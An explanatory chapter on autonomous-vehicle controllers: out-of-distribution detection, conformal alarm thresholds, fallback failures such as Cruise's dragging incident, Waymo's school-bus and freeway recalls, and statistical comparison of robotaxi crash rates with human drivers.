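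General knowledge can also introduce a weakness. Vision-language models can read text in a scene. In *CHAI* (2025), Luis Burbano and colleagues found that placing printed words there could change the decisions of systems built on such models, including one that drove a small robotic car. A controller that does not interpret text as instructions would not make this mistake, but it would also be less able to follow a handwritten sign about a closed road.

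Adversarial training prepares a policy for some of the situations people might stage to confuse a car, because it also searches for whatever the policy handles worst. But the generator described above favours paths that are plausible in normal traffic, and a person trying to confuse a car has no reason to stay within that limit. Removing the limit would bring back the freezing robot problem. A designer can instead reduce the effect of a single deceptive cue, for example by having the car check a sign against the map and the behaviour of other traffic. The person would then have to falsify several sources at once, which is harder but not impossible.

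## Detecting unfamiliar situations, falling back and repairing failures

Cars will always meet some situations that nobody prepared them for. A controller therefore needs a way to detect when it can't rely on its training and a safe fallback for those situations, and engineers need to repair the faults they find. Detection, fallback and repair all depend on estimates, so each can fail.

### Signs of an unfamiliar situation

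Engineers can train several networks on the same recordings, each from a different random starting point, and compare their outputs. The networks tend to agree in scenes like those in the recordings but can differ elsewhere. Suppose five networks output speeds of 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42 km/h on an ordinary street. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1.4 km/h. At a half-closed road they output 12, 38, 39, 40 and 41 km/h, and the standard deviation rises to 11 km/h. The car can treat a large spread as a warning and slow down.

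Engineers call such a group of networks an ensemble. It can still miss an unfamiliar situation, because networks trained on the same recordings have the same gaps. If deep water looks like the wet roads in the training data, all five may propose driving through it at 40 km/h. Running five networks also takes about five times the computing, so engineers often use one network with several output layers. If the layers they share discard information about the sheen of ice, none of the output layers can respond to it, and they will agree with one another.

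Another method measures how far the representation of the current scene lies from the representations of the training scenes. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance d, given by

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where z is the representation as a list of numbers, μ is its average over the training data and Σ records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. Suppose z contains only the car's speed and the average speed of the traffic around it, each with a standard deviation of 10 km/h and with a correlation of 0.9. If both speeds are 10 km/h above average, d is about 1. If the car is 10 km/h above average and the traffic is 10 km/h below, d is about 4.5, although neither speed is unusual by itself. The distance can therefore reveal a strange combination of ordinary things, like Koopman's person holding a loose stop sign, provided the representation describes the things that make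 it strange.

Detecting unfamiliar images by estimating their probability can also fail. In 2019 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported that some networks trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave such photographs lower probabilities than pictures of house numbers, which were not in the training data. Even a perfect measure of novelty would not measure danger. A van painted in an unusual pattern is unfamiliar but harmless, and a scene can look entirely familiar when a child is hidden behind an ordinary van.

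### What conformal prediction guarantees

The spread and the distance are only scores, and someone has to decide how high a score should raise an alarm. Conformal prediction, the method that uses past errors to size a forecast region, can also set this threshold. Engineers compute the score for n moments of ordinary driving that they did not use in training. When a new moment has score s, the software calculates

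p = (1 + how many of the n scores are at least s) / (n + 1)

and raises an alarm if p is no greater than a chosen rate α. If the new moment comes from the same mixture of driving as the n recorded ones, the chance of a false alarm is at most α. This holds for any network and any score.

The smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so 999 recorded moments are enough for a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, but a rate of one in a million requires 999,999. Successive seconds of driving are nearly identical, so the engineers would need to sample from far more than the 278 hours that a million seconds adds up to. Like the coverage of a forecast region, the false-alarm rate is only an average, and moving the fleet to a new city could raise it above α.

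The guarantee doesn't cover how many unfamiliar situations the alarm detects. If engineers used a random number as the score, the false-alarm rate would still be at most 0.1 per cent, but the alarm would also go off in only 0.1 per cent of floods. To measure detection, engineers have to test the alarm on unfamiliar situations, and they can only use those they have thought of or met.

### When detection is possible at all

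Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend a 2022 conference paper in which they asked when a system can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. In their model, a classifier sorts inputs into known classes and should put everything else into one extra class, for which it has no training examples. Its error is

R = (1 − w) R_in + w R_out,

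where R_in is the average error on familiar inputs, R_out is the average error on unfamiliar ones, and w is the weight on the unfamiliar ones. Nobody knows w in advance. Detection is learnable if some training method gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error as examples accumulate, whatever the value of w and for every pair of distributions under consideration.

The researchers prove that no method can do this if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are allowed to overlap in any way. Suppose a familiar shallow puddle and unfamiliar deep water produce the same image. Whichever label a detector gives that image will be wrong for one of them. The better label depends on w, so no single detector is best for every w, even with more recordings of puddles.

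Detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that ordinary fully connected networks can learn detection in this case only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are 2^120,000,000 possible 5-megapixel images at 24 bits per pixel, and the theorem concerns training sets that grow without limit, so it gives little assurance for any real fleet.

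The positive results show that detection is learnable in narrower cases, such as when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. A car should therefore be able to detect a lens covered in mud more reliably than deep water that resembles a puddle. The researchers conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere and that different settings need different algorithms. Their theory is about classifying inputs and doesn't directly cover a controller that outputs a path. The overlap argument still applies to driving, because it is another case of two situations that produce the same observation but call for different actions.

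### A thousand false alarms for each true one

A detector can be accurate and still be nearly useless if the danger is rare enough. Suppose one second of driving in a million is both dangerous and unfamiliar. A detector raises an alarm in 99 per cent of those seconds and in only 0.1 per cent of the others. In a million seconds, it raises on average 0.99 true alarms and

0.001 × 999,999 ≈ 1,000 false ones.

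That is 3.6 false alarms an hour, while a true one comes about once in 280 hours.

| False-alarm rate per second | False alarms | False alarms per true one | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.6 an hour | 1,010 | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | One every 2.8 hours | 101 | 1% |
| 0.001% | One every 28 hours | 10 | 9% |
| 0.0001% | One every 278 hours | 1 | 50% |

The table is based on a detector assumed to catch 99 per cent of dangers at every false-alarm rate. In practice, raising the threshold to avoid false alarms makes the detector miss more dangers.

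An alarm from the first detector raises the probability of danger a thousandfold, from one in a million to about one in a thousand. By the braking rule p > 1/(1 + H/B), stopping at every alarm makes sense only if the harm prevented when the danger is real is more than about 1,010 times as bad as a needless stop. Easing off for a few seconds is much less disruptive, so it is worthwhile at a lower ratio. Software can also wait until an alarm has lasted three seconds, but successive alarms, like successive video frames, are not independent. An odd-looking billboard can stay in view and keep triggering the alarm for that long. Waiting also delays the response to real danger, and at 40 km/h the car travels 33 metres in three seconds.

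### When the fallback is the mistake

After an alarm, the car needs a fallback, such as stopping, pulling over or asking a remote worker for help. Switching off the controller is not enough, because the car is still moving. A California State Assembly paper describes a Pony.ai test car whose driving system shut down after errors. The car soon hit barriers in the roadway.

Choosing a fallback also requires an estimate of the situation. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and began the usual response of pulling over out of traffic. The woman was under the car, and it dragged her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 mph.

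Pulling over is sensible after most minor side impacts, because it clears the lane. But the software had to allow for its classification being wrong. If dragging someone is 100,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should stay where it is whenever the chance of a person underneath exceeds about 1 in 100,000. After a collision with a pedestrian, hardly any evidence could justify putting the chance that low. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Techyes' *California dmv suspends cruise robotaxi permit safety* (2023) reports that Cruise could still test with human safety drivers. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a crash.

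### Asking a remote worker

A car can also stop and request remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives information or advice while the car's own system still does the driving. After the Santa Monica collision, for example, a Waymo agent in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB (2026).

The number of workers limits how many cars can use this fallback at once. Suppose each request takes 30 seconds. At 3.6 requests an hour, each car occupies a worker for 108 seconds an hour, so one worker can serve 33 cars. If every car starts sending a request every two minutes, the same worker can serve only four. The other cars have to wait, and any that stop in a junction block traffic.

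On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, a surge of requests caused delays, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Asking for confirmation was a reasonable precaution at one broken light, but it failed here because a power cut can make hundreds of cars send requests at the same time.

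Large events can also strain the system. Disabled Waymos probably contributed to severe congestion in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026). Sierra Daily News reports that California adopted rules in April 2026 that set standards for remote staff and let local emergency officials close an area to driverless cars. A car told to stay out of an area does not have to detect the problem there, but officials first have to know about it and define the area.

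### The school buses

Waymo's problems with school buses involved the controller's predictions, a remote worker's answer and a repair that may have been incomplete. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and to stay stopped. Atlanta's public schools counted six cases between May and 11 November 2025 in which a Waymo passed a bus with its stop arm out, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

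One of the Atlanta cases, on 22 September, led NHTSA to open a federal investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). A Waymo approached a stopped school bus from a side street and stopped at first. It then drove round the front of the bus, near students getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

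Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025 it produced a software release that changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path. Waymo says this design had not caused the behaviour before the release.

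Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while looking into a rise in the number of cars passing buses. The company installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritises clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. On 10 December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It linked 12 citations and no collisions to the fault. The fault cannot explain all the Atlanta cases, because those began in May, three months before the release.

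The violations continued in Austin, Texas. A school district memo of 20 November counted five since 5 November, when Waymo had told the district about the update by letter, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Some of those cars may not yet have received the update, but FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, after every affected car had received it. In early December the district had provided seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Video from 19 December appears to show a Waymo slowing without fully stopping while an adult and a child cross in front of it, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* (2026).

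On 12 January, an empty Waymo correctly stopped for a school bus that was loading students with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). It was the first vehicle to stop, in daylight and clear weather. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, and then an agent in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo drove past while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. No crash occurred.

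The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain the agent's answer. A Bayes filter would treat that answer as one more observation that might be wrong. Suppose the car had estimated a 90 per cent chance that the signals were active, and that agents answer such questions correctly 99 times in 100. A "No" then multiplies the odds of 9 to 1 by 0.01/0.99, which lowers the probability to about 8 per cent. Waiting another half a minute does little harm, so even an 8 per cent chance is a good reason to stay. Waymo has not published how its cars weigh an agent's answer against their own detections. The other drivers' behaviour was also misleading, unlike in the Atlanta flood, because five of them passed the bus when they should have stopped.

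Remote agents also make mistakes. In *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, Blad (2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that its cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week. If the cars asked for help in 1,000 of those encounters, and agents wrongly answered "No" once in every 1,000 answers, one car a week would get permission to pass a loading bus. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how much companies rely on remote workers.

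The NTSB was also looking into an Austin incident of 25 March, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether a recall had fixed the fault. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) quotes the agency saying that "a majority of incidents" came after the date of the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, The Straits Times reports.

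NHTSA can open a recall query without finding that the repair failed. The repair could have greatly reduced the rate of incidents even though most came after it, because the period after it was much longer. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the three months before the repair and 25 in the nine school months after it, the monthly rate would have fallen from 6.7 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the actual totals are confidential in NHTSA's filing. Waymo's reply doesn't establish whether the repair worked, because a citation requires a camera or a witness. However, the incidents in December and January show that the November software had not eliminated the behaviour.

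### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo's cars had similar trouble after the company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received and responded to closure information. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The company stopped freeway rides again and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June.

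According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software either failed to recognise the construction zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the school-bus fault, too, a rule that was sensible elsewhere had overridden a reason to stay out of the way. Waymo improved the recognition of construction zones, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Slowing down causes little delay if the car is wrong, although slowing suddenly on a freeway can endanger the vehicles behind. Waymo also expanded what remote workers could do if a car got into a construction zone.

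Every car had the new software by 29 June, and public freeway rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Other cities followed. On 5 November, three Waymos entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) gives both dates.

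The California DMV ordered Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways on 11 November and announced the order on 17 November. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) adds that the DMV noted that the earlier restriction and corrective actions had not prevented the new incidents. Waymo said the construction-zone encounters had involved no injuries or collisions.

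The order stays in force until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. It kept testing on freeways with people behind the wheel and continued its service on ordinary streets. As of 17 November, it had not said when freeway rides would resume.

The incidents often came in groups, with five cars in Phoenix on one day, seven in the Bay Area and three near Burlingame. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same place, as two did with the towed pickup. A fleet could limit this by closing a road to all its cars as soon as one entered it by mistake, but it would first have to recognise the mistake.

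### Why a repair can miss variants or cause new faults

Engineers repair the cause they have found, but the same bad decision can have several causes. A Waymo could pass a school bus because it calculated that it was blocking the way or because an agent gave it a wrong answer. Changing the priority between staying stopped and clearing the way fixes only the first cause. The freeway incidents also varied, involving signs on a ramp, cones between lanes and patrol cars that were still moving. Neither Waymo nor the DMV has published the cause of the November incidents, so they could be new variants or the old fault.

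Engineers can rarely test every variant. Suppose they distinguish 7 makes of bus, 4 directions of approach, 3 levels of daylight, 3 stages of the stop, whether other cars are passing and whether children are visible. That makes 7 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 1,008 combinations. Two cars that each complete a test every three minutes can cover only 160 of them in a four-hour session. Simulation can cover the rest quickly, but only for the factors that someone has listed, and a list made before January 2026 might well have omitted the possibility that a remote worker answers "No".

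A repair can also worsen behaviour that was good. A learned controller uses the same parameters in many situations, so training it to stop for more school buses may also make it stop for parked yellow vans. The school-bus fault arose from a similar interaction between components, when engineers changed the predictions and a rule they had not edited began to produce a different action. The new predictions may have been more accurate on average, in which case a test of the prediction component alone would have favoured the faulty release.

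Regression tests are meant to catch such side effects. Engineers save a set of situations, each with a description of acceptable behaviour, and run every new version of the software through all of them. The tests have to be closed-loop, so they run in a simulator. They also have to run long enough, because a school-bus test that ended as soon as the car stopped would have passed a version that drove off five seconds later.

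Finding rare faults takes many tests. If Waymo's cars met 3,000 school buses a week during the roughly seven weeks in which it received the 12 citations, there was one citation for about every 1,800 encounters. At that rate, a suite of 500 realistic test encounters would miss the fault three times in four, and it would take about 5,400 encounters to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. The true failure rate could be higher, because not every violation leads to a citation, but many faults are far rarer than this one.

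A useful test suite also includes cases where the old behaviour was right. After the school-bus repair, a car should still clear the way for an ambulance when no school bus is loading. If a new version corrects 40 saved cases and breaks 10, it has a net gain of 30, but the engineers still need to look at each of the 10, since one could involve a child. Adding cases after every incident makes old faults less likely to return, but offers much less protection against the first occurrence of a new fault.

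Waymo and its critics interpret its record of repairs differently. AutoConnectedCar's *Waymo Calls Robotaxis Off Freeways Due to Construction Zone Entries* (2026) lists recalls over flooded roads, school buses, gates and chains, telephone poles and towed vehicles, and describes Waymo as discovering its blind spots only after incidents. Waymo presents the recalls as signs of a working safety process. Both descriptions can be accurate. A company whose cars encounter many rare situations will keep discovering faults however good its process is, but a fault that recurs after its repair suggests the engineers did not find every cause or did not test enough variants.

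### Whether to keep driving during repairs

Before a company understands the cause of a fault, it can reduce the risk by keeping its cars away from the places or times where the fault matters. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company had completed more thorough updates. Waymo declined. In December, Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating during those hours or planned to.

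In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to suspend operations when its software is proven to be breaking traffic laws. He notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars. The case for suspending operations is strong when a known fault recurs and endangers children, because every car has the fault and the company cannot yet predict when it will appear. However, if the company suspended operations, some passengers would travel with human drivers instead, and Austin's buses had recorded more than 7,000 violations by vehicles of all kinds that school year, only 24 of them by Waymos.

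FOX 7 Austin quotes a district police official who considers the repeat violations more telling, because about 98 per cent of those who received a citation did not receive a second. Waymo is one registered owner with many cars, so the comparison is not quite fair. But those cars run the same software, so a complete repair would correct all of them at once, whereas each human driver has to learn separately. If Waymo had restricted its hours, it would have lost trips even on days when no car would have made the mistake, but it would also have protected students from violations with causes that the November repair did not address.

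## Measuring how often the controller fails and comparing it with human drivers

Whether a fleet should keep driving while engineers repair a fault depends partly on how often its cars crash compared with how often human drivers would in their place. A few million miles are enough to count minor collisions. Deaths and serious injuries are so much rarer that a fleet may need to drive hundreds of millions of miles before anyone can compare it with human drivers.

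### When nothing has happened yet

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a fatal crash, and let λ be its true rate of fatal crashes per mile. The chance of such a clean record is about e^(−λn). If λ is 3/n, that chance is e⁻³, or 5 per cent, and any higher rate makes it smaller still. With 95 per cent confidence, the true rate is therefore below

3/n.

If a controller drives 30 million miles without a death, the upper bound on its death rate is one per 10 million miles, about nine times the death rate on American roads.

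In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was at least as safe as American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives

n = 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million death-free miles required to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A single death, even one that the car did nothing to cause, would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are more common than deaths, so showing that the injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers would take only about 4 million injury-free miles. Kalra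 and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before releasing them.

The calculation assumes that the rate stays the same for all n miles. In a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out that this requires an unchanged system used in an unchanged way. Companies change their software many times in 275 million miles. Miles driven on earlier releases still provide evidence, because most of the software usually stays the same, but they should count for less than new miles, since a single release gave Waymo's cars the school-bus fault. If old miles counted for nothing, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would need 69 weeks on every release. An engineer might count each old mile as a fifth of a new one. Then 275 million old miles without a death would count as 55 million,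 and the upper bound would rise to 5.5 deaths per 100 million miles. No formula gives the right fraction, because it depends on what the new release might have broken.

### Making dangerous situations common in a simulator

Engineers can get evidence about a new release much sooner by making dangerous situations more common in a simulator and then correcting the results for that change. Suppose a child runs out from behind one parked van in 100,000, and the controller hits 2 per cent of those children. The true rate is one collision per 5 million vans, so an ordinary simulator would need 500 million vans to produce 100 collisions.

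The engineers instead make a child run out from behind every second van. Now 10,000 vans produce 5,000 children and about 100 collisions. Children run out 50,000 times as often in this simulator as in reality, so each collision counts as 1/50,000 of a collision:

100 × (1/50,000) / 10,000 = 1 in 5 million.

This estimate is as precise as one from 500 million ordinary vans. Statisticians call the method importance sampling. In general, if an episode x has probability p(x) in real traffic and q(x) in the simulator, each crash gets the weight p(x)/q(x), and the estimated crash rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of episodes. *TeraSim* (2025) explains that a fixed list of difficult scenarios can't provide such an estimate because it doesn't include how often each one occurs in real traffic.

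The weights are only as accurate as p(x). If children really run out from behind one van in 20,000, the true collision rate is five times the estimate, and simulating more vans would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate. Researchers therefore try to match their simulators to real crash records. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports 2.93 crashes per million miles in a simulated version of Mcity, a test site at the University of Michigan, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's real crash data. The match is less impressive because the method was designed to produce it. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes how the researchers adjusted the frequency of each kind of simulated driver error until the crash frequencies came close to the real ones.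 They also assumed that crashes increase in proportion to the errors that cause them. And researchers can't learn much from crashes between human drivers about how people behave around a car with nobody in it.

Simulators can also misrepresent how often conditions occur together. According to *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), they nearly always vary physical conditions independently. If heavy rain and a slippery road each occur in 1 per cent of episodes, such a simulator produces both together once in 10,000 episodes. But rain makes roads slippery, so the true figure could be close to one in 100. Reweighting also cannot account for situations that the simulator never produces, which include much of the long tail.

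### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles (with no human driver in the car), close to Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 95 per cent. Its rate of crashes with any reported injury was 82 per cent lower, at 0.67 per million miles compared with 3.77. These figures include every such crash involving a Waymo, whoever caused it.

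A rate of 0.01 is too heavily rounded to be much use, but we can work out the count from other figures on the same page. Waymo says it had 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, and gives the unrounded reduction as 94.82 per cent. The expected number for human drivers is therefore 55/0.9482 = 58, and Waymo had about 3, which agrees with the city figures.

| City | Rider-only miles | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo |
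|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 9 | 1 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 32 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 4 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 2 | 0 |

The expected figures add up to 57 because of rounding. Waymo's downloadable files also list the federal report number and outcome of every crash, so outsiders can check how each crash was classified.

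With only three serious crashes, chance could easily have made the count one or six. If crashes happen independently, the exact 95 per cent Poisson interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8. That is 0.002 to 0.032 serious crashes per million miles, or 85 to 99 per cent fewer than the benchmark, treating the benchmark as exact. We can be very confident that Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes than the benchmark, but the size of the reduction is less certain than "95 per cent" suggests.

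In earlier releases, Waymo gave the reduction as 92 per cent at 170 million miles and, three months later, 94 per cent at 220 million. Both figures again correspond to about three crashes. The percentage has risen because the fleet kept driving without another one. At the rate of the first 170 million miles, a gap that long would happen by chance about one time in six, so the rise is not good evidence that the controller has improved. The rise may also be partly temporary, because Waymo takes the severity of a serious crash from the police report and records the case as "unknown" if it has not obtained the report by the time it publishes.

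### Where the human benchmark comes from

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that comparing crashes per mile is fair only if the roads and driving conditions match. Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and state estimates of miles driven in the counties where its cars operate. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways.

They then adjust for where in each county the robotaxis drive. Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles in a city centre and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20 per cent of their driving in the centre. Their average is 2.8. If robotaxis do 70 per cent of their driving in the centre, the fair benchmark is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. The adjustment can change the benchmark substantially, so Waymo publishes the mileage data behind it.

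The researchers also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's rate counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so it should be compared with the second figure. Using the first would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is relative to human drivers.

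Waymo corrects the human injury-crash rate for unreported crashes. It uses a federal estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so it divides the recorded rate by 0.68. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82 per cent. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the benchmark isn't adjusted for time of day because the mileage estimates are annual averages.

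The benchmark includes all drivers, even drunk ones and those in old cars without automatic braking. The reinsurer Swiss Re has worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises their largest study, which covers 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference. Nobody has a comparable rate for sober, attentive drivers, because no one records how many miles people drive in that state.

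### What outside analysts found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has done the most substantial outside check. Its researchers read the crash reports that companies filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024 and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

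The 68 per cent reduction is smaller than Waymo's own figures mainly because the study includes minor crashes. For injury crashes, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a reduction of 81 per cent, almost the same as Waymo's. The results vary by city. The reduction in all crashes was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin the crash rate was 4 per cent higher than for human drivers, though the sample there was small. Waymo (2025) says that police records in California systematically omit crashes without injuries, which would make human drivers there appear safer than they are. This can't fully explain San Francisco's smaller reduction, because Los Angeles is also in California and had a reduction of 71 per cent.

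The analysis was independent, but the crash reports and mileage came from Waymo. Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluations. They also object that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has already mapped, and that severe crashes are few. The result is therefore limited to such roads, and the interval around three crashes is wide because the count is so small. Noah Goodall, an outside researcher interviewed in Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions*, considers Waymo the best of the companies at this kind of work and notes that it publishes in reputable journals.

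*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the kinds of crash that automated cars and human drivers have, without using mileage. The share of crashes involving a single vehicle was between a fifth and just over half as large for automated cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes are counted. In fairly severe rear-end crashes, automated cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Jang used a language model to classify the crashes, and it agreed with the official fields on crash type only 74 per cent of the time. The single-vehicle result holds after correcting for those errors, and the rear-end result does not depend on the language model.

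Jang also measured how much empty cars, which have no occupants to injure, make robotaxis look safer. More than half of the driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers. Among the more severe crashes, 44 per cent of driverless crashes with passengers caused an injury, compared with 14 per cent of those without and 66 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in severity between robotaxis and human drivers. If all the robotaxis had carried passengers, the share of their severe crashes causing an injury might have risen from 28 to 44 per cent. Applying the same ratio to Waymo's record would raise its rate from 0.67 to about 1.04 injury crashes per million miles and cut its reduction relative to human drivers from 82 to 72 per cent. This estimate is rough because trips with passengers may take different routes at different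 times.

Waymo answers that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags, which inflate whether or not anyone is inside, went off in 82 per cent fewer crashes. Empty cars make the reduction in injuries look larger than it is, but they can't be the main reason for it.

### Deaths, freeways and failures without a crash

Waymo does not publish a separate death rate, because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles, and there would be a 5 per cent chance of no deaths at all. Waymo has instead simulated fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its controller avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The result suggests that the cars would prevent many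 deaths, but the sample could not include the kinds of crash that only a robotaxi would cause.

The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo says its mileage is limited. Its freeway service stopped in November 2026, so that mileage will grow slowly.

Many of the failures in earlier sections would not appear in these statistics. Waymo linked no collisions to the school-bus fault, and its cars entered construction zones on freeways without hurting anyone. A controller could regularly pass school buses that were loading children for months while its injury rate improved. Safety analysts would need to count such violations separately and divide them by the number of buses the cars met. A matching figure for human drivers is seldom available.

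### Tesla and other operators

For other companies, the main obstacle is missing mileage data. Federal rules require them to report crashes but not miles, and IIHS says that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS researchers found ten police-reportable crashes involving Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. That would be more than twice the human rate in the study if Zoox's cars had driven 1 million miles, but only a quarter of it if they had driven 10 million.

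Tesla accounts for most of the federal crash reports on driver-assistance systems. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this more to the size of Tesla's fleet than to a higher risk per mile. Even a per-mile crash rate would measure the driver and the software together, because a human supervises these cars. Drivers can prevent crashes that the controller would have caused if they take over in time, but they may fail to do so if they trust the system too much. The crash rate therefore can't predict how the same software would perform without a driver, so Tesla's robotaxis need their own driverless crash rate.

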